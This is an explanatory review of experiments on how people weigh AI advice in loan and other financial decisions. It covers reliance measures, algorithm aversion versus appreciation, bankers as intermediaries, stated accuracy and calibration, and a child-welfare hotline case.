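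Take 100 loans on which an officer's first answer differs from the AI's. Sixty of the applicants have salaries, and on those the AI is right 80% of the time. The other 40 are self-employed, like the electrician, and there the AI is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the officers hear about contracts that the form has no field for. The ideal user follows the AI on every salaried applicant and the officer's first answer on everyone else. Compare two officers, Ana and Ben, who don't stick to that rule (within each type of applicant, they choose at random whom to follow):

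| | Follows AI on salaried applicants (of 60) | Follows AI on self-employed applicants (of 40) | Expected right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 68 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 56 |
| Always keep the first answer | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Ana follows the AI 60 times, as often as the ideal user, but still does worse than if she had copied it throughout. Her shortfall of 20 decisions comes from following the AI on the wrong loans, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Ben follows it 80 times, which is too often, but nobody who followed it 80 times could have chosen the loans better, so his shortfall of eight is reliance loss. Ana needs help recognising the kind of applicant the AI misjudges, and advice to trust it more or less would be wrong for her.

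The ideal user is also wrong on 24 of the 100 loans. By the usual definitions, 12 of these errors are overreliance and 12 are underreliance, although no one with the same information could have avoided them. The ideal user's relative AI reliance is 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 0.7. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a perfect 1 on both is a theoretical goal, and call a person's reliance appropriate if it achieves complementarity. Ben passes that test, with 68 correct decisions against 60 and 40, but he achieves only half of the ideal user's gain, eight decisions out of 16.

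The same calculation can be done in dollars, which accounts for some mistakes costing more than others. It also accounts for cases where it hardly matters whether the officer follows the AI or their own judgment. If the AI and the officer are equally good at judging some type of applicant, a researcher who counts cases will still record overreliance and underreliance, even though the officer's choice between the two loses no money.

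It is hard to determine what the ideal user would know, because real loan files are rarely identical and researchers can't look up how often the AI was right on files like a given one. Guo and colleagues instead calculate an upper and a lower limit on how well that user could do. For the upper limit, they let the ideal user choose with hindsight. On the ten loans from earlier, this user would get nine right and miss only the loan that both the person and the AI got wrong. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they had set aside. Both limits require people's first answers and known outcomes, and a bank doesn't know the outcomes for applicants it turned down.

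Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments this way. In the first, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from also considering their judgments, so the experiment could show little complementarity whatever the participants did. In the second, people answered questions from an American law school admission test and did better with the AI than either the people or the AI did alone. The original researchers had suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, as with Ana. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no, so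 an experiment's answer format can affect how competent its participants seem.

These reanalyses used the hindsight limit, which overstates how well an ideal user could do, but Guo and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with the lower limit.

### Trust ratings and small bonuses

Nearly all the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collect ratings of some kind, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements like "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Trust ratings are much simpler to collect than data on reliance, but they measure an attitude rather than what people do. Schemmer and colleagues note that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option. A study by He and colleagues found that trust ratings were correlated with how people relied on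 the AI. But a high rating can't show that someone relies on the AI appropriately, because a person who trusts it completely will follow its bad advice along with the good.

Behaviour is better evidence, provided that participants try. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 online studies of decisions with AI paid their participants. Forty-seven mentioned both a base payment and a bonus, and most of the others mentioned only a base payment. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the amount. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* paid a flat £2.50 for about 17 minutes, so participants earned the same whether or not they checked the advice. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer, up to a maximum bonus of €1.92. Kaur and colleagues worry that on a platform where people work for money, the payment replaces the stakes of the decision.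 For example, a participant deciding whether to refuse a hypothetical family a home loan may care more about finishing in time for the next job than about the family.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger bonuses would change the results. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people overrelied less when a right answer was worth more to them relative to the effort of checking. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points at the lower stakes, and higher stakes made no significant difference to that effect. Higher stakes did reduce the advice's boost to people's confidence by a little under a quarter. The extra money therefore seems to have made people somewhat less confident but no better at resisting bad advice. The participants answered at most a handful of questions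 each, and none of them risked losing a job over a mistake.

### The two-hundredth loan

Participants judged ten loans in the study by He and colleagues and 40 in the one by Green and Chen. A loan officer may use the same model for years, and could come to follow it out of habit, learn where it goes wrong, or get tired of its warnings. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had dealt with such changes. Most of the trials were in medicine.

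They separate several effects that a single average mixes together. Imagine a bank that looks at the average profit its officers make on their two-hundredth loan:

| Officer's experience of the AI | Average profit on the 200th loan |
|---|---|
| never had it | 600 dollars |
| gets it for the first time on this loan | 650 dollars |
| has had it on every loan, including this one | 620 dollars |
| had it until now, but not on this loan | 570 dollars |

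The immediate effect of the advice is a gain of 50 dollars a loan. Habituation, the difference between long use and first use, reduces that by 30 dollars, so the bank's overall gain from the AI is 20 dollars a loan. The "skilling" effect is the difference between officers who have just lost the AI and officers who never had it. Here it is minus 30 dollars, which would mean that using the AI has made officers worse at judging loans by themselves. A short experiment can measure roughly the immediate effect, which would make this AI look more than twice as valuable as it is.

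Repeated exposure also weakens the two-stage design slightly. A participant's first answer on the tenth loan is supposed to show what they would do without AI, but by then they have seen nine pieces of advice and may have started to imitate the model. To measure these effects separately, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving the AI to some people throughout a trial, never giving it to others, and having further groups start or stop using it at different times. A lender introducing a new model could do this by switching it on at some branches before others and later switching it off for a few officers.

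## Do people give financial advice from an AI more or less weight than advice from a person?

In experiments, people often weigh the same advice differently depending on whether it comes from a model or a person, but they don't always favor the same source. If the electrician's loan officer is told the risk of default is 18%, it shouldn't matter whether the estimate came from a model or from a colleague who had read the file, as long as the two are equally reliable. The two findings that framed the debate, "algorithm aversion" in 2015 and "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, contradict each other less than their names suggest, and neither comes from lending.

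### Losing confidence in a model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how former students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

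Before choosing between the model's predictions and their own, a quarter of the participants saw how accurate the model was on 15 practice students, a quarter saw how accurate they were themselves, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them.

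On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who hadn't seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own predictions stayed between about 2.5 and 2.7 in every group, although they made bigger mistakes than the model. Seeing the model's results therefore lowered confidence in it only to about the level of participants' confidence in themselves. This still led many people not to choose the model, because across the five studies most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

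The same thing happened when participants guessed how US states rank by number of departing air passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. But they also expected a human to get about 17 exactly right, while people actually got about two. Seeing their own mistakes hardly lowered participants' confidence in themselves.

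Loan officers who follow an AI model's advice can see when an approved applicant defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If seeing the model's mistakes makes them trust it less, they would lose trust mainly in its approvals, which could make an already cautious officer more cautious.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, for instance by moving a student's predicted rank up or down a few percentiles. Such changes can make a good model's forecast slightly worse, but it may still be more accurate than the one a person would have made alone. Loan officers who can override the AI already have far more control than this. They usually have to decide how much weight to give its advice, rather than whether to use it at all.

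### More weight for the same advice

In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, saw some advice and estimated again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the person's actual weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way to the advice when they read that it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they read that it came from people.

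People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice in less mathematical tasks. When participants predicted where songs would place in the charts, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from other people. When they predicted how much one stranger would like another as a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

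People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of those people, picked at random. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's estimate outright and moved halfway towards the person's. They actually moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the person's, so they fell further short of the ideal weight with the algorithm. A bank's officers might likewise rate a model above their colleagues and still rely on it too little.

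Professional experience didn't help people use an algorithm's advice in the one experiment that tested it. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 lay participants and 70 American national security professionals. The lay participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants'. Loan officers may also give advice little weight, but they see many more cases of one kind than someone who forecasts international sanctions.

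### Why the two results differ

The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw the algorithm's track record. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human forecasters, but this advantage shrank or disappeared once people saw the model make mistakes. Later writers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, which it doesn't show.

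Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the air passenger task without showing anyone the model's record, 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore ordinary overconfidence, which would also lead people to reject a colleague's advice. But overconfidence can't explain all of it, because some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between the model and a stranger, and they also became less likely to choose the model after seeing its mistakes.

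The results also depend on how researchers measure people's use of advice. In the 2015 studies, people had to use either the model's predictions or their own for the whole set of paid predictions. Someone who would ideally give the model a weight of 0.45 and their own judgment 0.55 might well choose their own predictions and be classified as averse to algorithms. In an experiment that measures the weight of advice, the same person would be classified as appreciating algorithms if they gave human advice a weight of only 0.30.

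People have views about which tasks suit a machine. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave over 1,100 online workers identical advice under an "AI" or a "human" label and told both groups that the adviser was right 80% of the time. On three tasks, most participants thought an AI would do better than an average person, and they changed their answers more often when the advice carried the AI label. On the fourth, spotting sarcasm in online posts, 80% thought people would do better, and the human label had more effect. When participants did use the advice, they moved about as far towards it under either label.

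One of the three tasks resembles judging a loan application. Participants judged whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and marital status. They were about 70% accurate before seeing advice, and their accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and by 2.4 when it was labelled as coming from a person. Loan officers might likewise favour a model's advice if they see credit risk as a calculation, or a colleague's if they see it as a judgment of character. The experiment can't confirm this, because guessing a stranger's income puts nobody's money at risk.

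### Bank customers choose which loans to fund

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this question with customers of a large German savings bank, who decided whether to invest in real personal loans to other people. The customers received advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had used the AI.

To produce the advice, the researchers trained a neural network on over a million finished loans from a peer-to-peer lender. Its predictions of whether borrowers would default were correct for 73% of the test loans. Then 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers picked ten loans for the customers and used the advisers' most common final recommendation and risk rating for each loan as the advice.

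The bankers changed the AI's advice on six of the ten loans. On four they changed only the risk rating, and on two they also changed the recommendation on whether to invest. The AI's and the bankers' recommendations were each right on seven of the ten loans, so customers who preferred the bankers' version gained no accuracy from it.

Research assistants approached customers in two branches in October and November 2021. Of the 137 who took part, Yang and colleagues analysed 130, leaving out seven who had given the same answers throughout. For each loan, customers could invest 100 euros or keep them. They saw seven facts, including the borrower's income and occupation, the interest rate and the purpose of the loan, and made a first decision. Then they saw the advice and decided again. The 130 customers were in three groups:

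- 45 customers heard that the advice came from an AI.
- 42 heard that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI.
- 43 got the same advice as the second group but heard only about the banker.

Every participant received ten euros. Twenty also won a lottery that paid each winner for one of their 20 decisions, 107.65 euros on average. Any single decision had less than a 1% chance of being paid out, so its 100 euros were worth about 70 cents on average. That is small for an investment, but much more than the 5p at stake in each of He and colleagues' loan decisions.

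Four loans came with identical advice from the AI and from the banker with the AI. Customers' final decisions on these matched the advice 68% of the time in the AI group and 79% of the time in the banker-with-AI group. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for customers' first decisions, age, attitude to risk and other differences, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. They also analysed loans rated above "moderate" risk separately:

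| Loans | Extra following with a banker involved | Change in payoff, as estimated from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.5 points | +45% |
| Riskier | 21.3 points | +121% |
| Safer | 9.4 points (could be chance) | −1% (could be chance) |

The 45% gain is less impressive than it sounds because Yang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses very heavy weight. For example, if a defaulted loan returned nothing and customers avoided such a loss in eight of every 100 decisions, the analysis would show a gain of about 45%, but customers would be only about eight euros better off per decision.

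The estimates also depend on fewer loans than the table suggests. The analysis gives each version of the advice on each loan its own baseline. On the six loans where the AI and the bankers gave different advice, this baseline absorbs any difference between the two groups, so in practice the estimated effect of the banker comes from the other four loans. The comparison of riskier and safer loans splits those four into even smaller groups. The results are reasonable evidence that the banker's involvement increased the use of the advice, but weak evidence about which loans it matters for.

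### Better advice, or more reassurance?

Yang and colleagues think the banker persuaded customers by making them feel more comfortable. They draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that distinguishes between weighing a message's content and responding to cues such as who delivers it. People are thought to rely more on such cues when they are uncertain, which would fit the larger effect on risky loans.

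Customers followed the advice about five points more when they heard only about the banker than when they heard about both the banker and the AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI together to make fewer mistakes than the AI alone, because they should then have followed the advice less when they heard only about the banker. They may still have thought that bankers judge loans better than AIs.

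Yang and colleagues helped address that possibility with a follow-up experiment in the summer of 2024, recruiting 100 German speakers online and analysing data from 87. This time both groups received identical advice on all ten loans and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often. They still followed the advice more when a banker was involved, by about seven points after adjustment. That is half the effect found in the bank, but the samples are so small that the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

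The online participants also answered questions about their adviser. Among those who had been unsure of their first decisions, people reported more "emotional trust" when a banker was involved, meaning roughly that they felt more comfortable relying on the adviser. People with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement, through emotional trust, added four points to how much unsure participants followed the advice. They detected no such effect among confident participants. They also found no such pattern for beliefs about the adviser's competence or for the feeling that the adviser shared responsibility for the decision.

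Reassurance is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Participants rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just taken the advice. Emotional trust was also the only one of five candidate explanations to show the pattern, in a group of 87 people.

Whatever the explanation, a banker can increase customers' use of advice without improving the advice. This helped customers here because the recommendations were right more often than not. Yang and colleagues warn that bankers' involvement would lead more customers into bad loans if the AI were poor and the bankers rarely corrected it.

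These findings don't show how customers weigh an AI against a banker who works without one, because all the bankers had seen the AI's rating. They also don't show how loan officers would react. Nervous customers may find a banker reassuring, but that reason is unlikely to apply to loan officers, who are bankers themselves.

### Pensions and other choices about money

Other experiments on financial advice don't involve loans. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk themselves, so the task was familiar. A computer simulated how each portfolio would grow until the employee turned 60, and the employee received a bonus of up to 30,000 won (just over $20) depending on the result.

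Each participant chose a portfolio, saw one of two that GPT models had produced in 2024, and could then revise their choice. One recommended portfolio was aggressive, with 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the other was cautious, with 20%. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 14 percentage points in their high-risk share, compared with the 40 points there would have been if everyone had copied the advice. Across all eleven products, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios (with a margin of error from 30% to 43%).

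About 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who made changes and 0.41 among all participants. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. The aggressive advice raised expected returns by 1.2 percentage points a year and volatility by 2.1 points compared with the cautious advice, so the choice of AI affected how much risk people took. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in return per unit of risk.

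Some participants were overconfident here too. 27% believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, and 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved their portfolios 14% of the way toward the AI's, compared with 26% for everyone else. But Choi and colleagues asked about this belief after the decision, so people who had ignored the advice may have been justifying their choice.

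Nobody in this experiment received human advice, so it can't show whether people give AI advice more or less weight than advice from a person. The overall weight of 0.41 is slightly above the 0.30 to 0.35 that Logg and colleagues report as typical for human advice, but those figures come from simpler tasks in which people estimated a single number. A pension saver can also follow a recommendation partway, while a loan officer can only approve or refuse.

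*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (Caro, Colliard and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which people estimated Airbnb prices. They relied more on an algorithm when its description said it incorporated human expertise. This fits what happened at the savings bank.

In a simulated financial market studied by Kormylo and colleagues, by contrast, participants rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, which cut their earnings by 20%, but did not reject an algorithm's advice when the monetary risk was the same. A banker may therefore reassure customers only as long as they don't suspect the banker of working for a commission. At the savings bank, the customers who heard only about a banker also heard that the banker had a financial interest in their investing well.

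In experiments by Bockstedt and Buckman, participants preferred human help when the researchers described pay as a gain for good work, and became more open to AI help when they described it as a loss for poor work. Lenders worry a lot about losses, so this might make them more open to AI advice.

### The same weight whatever you know

A model's advice deserves less weight when a loan officer has reliable soft information that the model lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people instead average their own forecast and the algorithm's in roughly fixed proportions, a habit called "naive advice weighting".

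Suppose a loan officer always moves 60% of the way from a first estimate to the AI's risk score. The electrician and a plumber apply for the same loan, and the AI gives both a score of 18%. The officer knows about the electrician's maintenance contract, which lowers the real risk to 10%. The officer has no information about the plumber beyond what the model uses, but has a good feeling and guesses 8%. The plumber's real risk is 18%, as the model estimated. The bank should approve anyone whose risk is below 14.3%.

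| | Officer's first estimate | AI's score | Officer's final estimate | Decision | Real risk | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 10% | 18% | 14.8% | refuse | 10% | 300 dollars of missed profit |
| Plumber | 8% | 18% | 14.0% | approve | 18% | 260 dollars lost |

The officer relies too much on the AI for the electrician and too little for the plumber. No single fixed weight would lead to the right decision on both, because the officer would approve the electrician only with a weight below 0.54 and refuse the plumber only with a weight above 0.63. Training the officer to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore correct at most one of the two decisions.

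Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments in which people predicted demand for a product. According to Caro and colleagues, participants followed the algorithm too closely when their own private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Choi and colleagues, who discuss the same work, say the weight people give the algorithm responds, but only weakly, to whether their own forecast or the algorithm's is more informative.

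This could explain why people's overrides often make decisions worse even though people sometimes know things the algorithm doesn't.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it helped to tell people which inputs the algorithm uses. People could then work out whether its forecast already included what they knew. A bank could try this by stating on the loan officer's screen that the model doesn't use signed contracts. However, the experiments didn't involve loan decisions, and the officer would still have to judge how much a two-year contract with a housing company reduces the risk of default.

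## Can people tell when the AI is wrong about a loan?

Lay participants mostly can't tell when the AI is wrong about a loan, judging by the experiment whose design later lending studies followed, which Green and Chen ran on Mechanical Turk in March 2019. Participants saw the same seven facts about each borrower that the model used, so they could correct the model only by using those facts better than it did.

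### Six ways to show the same score

Each of the 732 people in the loan part of the experiment judged 40 loans, drawn at random from a set of 300. They earned $2, plus up to $2 more depending on their Brier scores.

The model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 71% of the time, which researchers report as an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Green and Chen say other models of loan default perform about as well, so their participants weren't getting unusually poor advice.

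Participants were in one of six conditions, and Green and Chen calculated a "gain" for each:

gain = (average score in the condition − average score without advice) / (model's average score − average score without advice)

People averaged 0.757 without advice and 0.802 when they saw the model's risk score. The model itself averaged 0.823, so people who saw the score closed 68% of the gap between unaided people and the model (0.045 of 0.066).

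| Condition | People | What they saw | Average Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 112 | the loan file only | 0.757 | 0 |
| Score shown | 124 | the file and the model's risk score | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Score preselected | 129 | the same, with the model's answer already filled in | no detectable difference from "score shown" | |
| Own estimate first | 131 | the file, then the risk score, with an estimate after each | 0.813 | 0.82 |
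| Explanation | 123 | the risk score and the features that raised or lowered it most | no detectable difference from "score shown" | |
| Outcome feedback | 113 | the risk score and, after each estimate, whether the borrower defaulted | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Model alone | | | 0.823 | 1 |

(The rounded scores give a gain of 0.85 for the people who made their own estimate first, but Green and Chen report 0.82.)

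People did better with advice in every condition, but never as well as the model. It helped to ask people for their own estimate first, and later lending studies, including the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, adopted that format.

Outcome feedback backfired. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so the outcome of a single loan makes 0% or 100% look like the right answer and a sensible risk score of 20% look wrong. After seeing their first outcome, people in this condition answered 0% almost three times as often as before. That was rarely a good estimate, because 26% of the 300 loans ended in default. Loan officers who learn about defaults one at a time could draw the same false lesson more slowly.

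### What people learned from the scores

People who had the advice achieved a gain of 0.68, but they could have done slightly better without reading any loan files. Answering 30% for every loan would give an average score of 0.806, a gain of 0.74. Without advice, people averaged 0.757, barely more than the 0.75 they would have got by answering 50% every time. So the advice may have helped largely by showing people roughly how common defaults are, rather than which borrowers were likely to default.

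The results for people who made their own estimate first fit this reading. Their first estimates scored 0.799 on average, compared with 0.757 for people without advice, although both groups had only the file to work from. Most of their improvement over that group therefore came before they saw the risk score for the loan in question. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the model's scores for some loans trained people to predict others better, and they report a sharp improvement right after the first loan. People can learn from one risk score that a typical risk is closer to 20% than to 50%, but they can't learn much about how income or interest rates affect default.

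A loan officer who knows only the average risk is of little use to a lender, because the lender has to choose between applicants. The electrician's bank rejects applicants whose risk is above 14%, so an officer who estimated every applicant's risk at 30% would never make a loan.

### Judging the model's performance

Green and Chen proposed three principles for people who make predictions with a model's help:

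- Accuracy: they should predict better with the model than without it.
- Reliability: they should be able to judge their own performance and the model's, and rely on the model more when it performs better.
- Fairness: they should not let a person's race, gender or similar characteristics bias how they use the model.

Participants generally met the first principle. Green and Chen could test the third only in the pretrial part of the experiment.

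Participants did badly on reliability. At the end, they rated their confidence in their decisions and the model's accuracy on scales from 1 to 5. People with better estimates were not more confident in any condition. When the model's answer was preselected, or when people estimated first, more confident participants did worse. In the same two conditions, people rated the model as more accurate when it had done worse on their loans.

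These tests were hard to pass, though. Everyone had the same model, and it did better for some participants only because they happened to get loans it predicted well. Over 40 loans, this luck would typically change the model's average score by only about 0.03. Most participants also never found out whether any borrower had repaid, so they had to judge the model by how plausible its predictions looked. Those who got outcome feedback had a fairer chance, but they couldn't judge the model's accuracy either.

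Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the advice for the individual loans where it turned out to be better. They did so only when they saw explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because in the pretrial part people who saw explanations relied on the model more when it was worse.

Passing this test may be close to impossible. Suppose the model gives two borrowers a risk of 20%, and one repays while the other defaults. Its Brier score is 0.96 for the first and 0.36 for the second. To pass, a participant would have to follow the advice more closely for the borrower who repaid, using only facts the model had already used. They could do this only by finding a pattern the model had missed or by luck. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about people's judgment in general than about this arrangement, in which reviewers who know nothing beyond the model's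 inputs are unlikely to catch its mistakes.

Many organisations nevertheless rely on human reviewers to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warn of "an empty cycle of oversight", in which an organisation adopts a model to improve on its staff's decisions and then asks the same staff to oversee the model.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

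A bank could tell its officers how often the model is right. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether this changes how people use the model's advice. The 281 participants judged ten loan applications from the Dream Housing Finance data, first alone and then with advice that was right on seven of them.

| What participants saw | People | Correct final decisions |
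|---|---|---|
| the recommendation | 87 | 54% |
| the recommendation and "75% accurate" | 92 | 55% |
| the same, plus an everyday comparison | 102 | 48% |

The AI's accuracy was compared with the punctuality of French trains, the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts or the effectiveness of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine. Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparison detectably changed how much people relied on the advice. Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 70% of the time.

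Participants followed about 79% of the wrong recommendations and only about 65% of the right ones. Because only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, their mistakes were split almost evenly between following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. People probably followed wrong advice more often partly because the applications were hard. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got just 43% of them right, so wrong advice often matched what people already thought.

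An overall accuracy figure can't help people tell which recommendations are wrong, because it is the same for every loan. It could only have persuaded participants to follow the advice more often, which would have helped in this study. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. That would fit the overconfidence found in other research on advice, but the researchers didn't ask participants how well they thought they were doing.

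The figure may also have been too low to influence anyone. He and colleagues discuss an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. People agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they didn't know its accuracy, and about 80% of the time when they read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference.

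The lower accuracy of people who saw a comparison is harder to explain. He and colleagues think it may have made the risk of following the AI more vivid. One participant thought both weather forecasts and the AI were wrong most of the time. In a follow-up with 248 people, the three comparisons didn't differ in their effect on reliance. But everyone saw comparisons, so the follow-up couldn't show whether people would have done better without them. In a later study, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) again found no measurable benefit from analogies, although participants' comments suggested good ones might help.

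### Confidence in a single recommendation

Telling people how confident the model is about each loan changes their decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight applications from the same loan data. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation along with its confidence, and the odds that they agreed with it were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. An increase of that size would raise agreement from 60% to 84%.

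In this experiment, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano had picked the loans to include many mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often real models are confidently wrong. The experiment shows that people tend to trust a model's stated confidence, even after eight practice loans on which they learned the right answers. A bank that displays a model's confidence therefore needs to check that the model is right more often when its confidence is high.

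People can recognise a useless model if they see enough outcomes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 175 lay participants to act as loan officers on 20 loans each. After each decision, participants learned whether the borrower had repaid and rated their trust in the model. They trusted it least when the outcomes were random and unrelated to its predictions.

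Participants didn't notice smaller faults. They trusted a well-calibrated model about as much as one whose probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average, an error hardly anyone could detect from 20 loans. Green and Chen's participants also had only small differences to find, since they all used the same reasonably good model.

Nizri and colleagues found a way to make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. According to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values used in the study, a stated 90% chance of repayment feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the displayed probabilities to cancel out this effect. This adjustment doesn't help loan officers notice when the model is wrong, though a lender might still want them to follow a good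 model more closely.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Experienced staff with more information have caught many wrong scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that turns public records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some wrong data, so workers had seen wrong scores on some calls.

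*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that hotline workers saw with the scores that the correct data would have produced. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low, but only around 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers therefore seem to have picked out families who needed help, although nobody knows what social workers would have found if they had visited the families who weren't visited.

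Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. Workers investigated 66% of all the calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels.

The workers had several advantages over Green and Chen's participants. They had heard the call, which the model didn't use. They could look up the correct data, which were still in the county's records. And they had learned to interpret those records before the model existed.

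The records may also explain why workers caught low scores more easily. The fault often replaced real entries with zeros, so the model could score a family with a long history of child-welfare cases as if it had none. A worker who opened the file would see that history. Likewise, if a bank's database wrongly listed the electrician's existing debts as zero, an officer could spot the repayments on a bank statement without being good at predicting defaults.

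In the hotline study, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if correct data would have changed it, while Green and Chen judged their model by what borrowers went on to do. The hotline workers' success doesn't show that experienced staff can predict better than a model that has the right data, or that lay participants would have failed if they had seen the same records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions rather than running an experiment, so they also couldn't separate the effects of the call, the records and the workers' experience. They ask whether workers hired after the model arrived would do as well. Lenders have the same reason to worry about new officers who have never judged an application without a risk score.

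### Facts to check and outcomes to predict

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks with a right answer that people could in principle find now, such as diagnosing a disease, from predictions about what someone will do later. The AI's mistakes should be easier to catch in the first kind of task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a set of requirements with an AI's help. (A default judgment is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, not a finding that they defaulted on a loan.) The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they and the AI generally did better together than either did alone.

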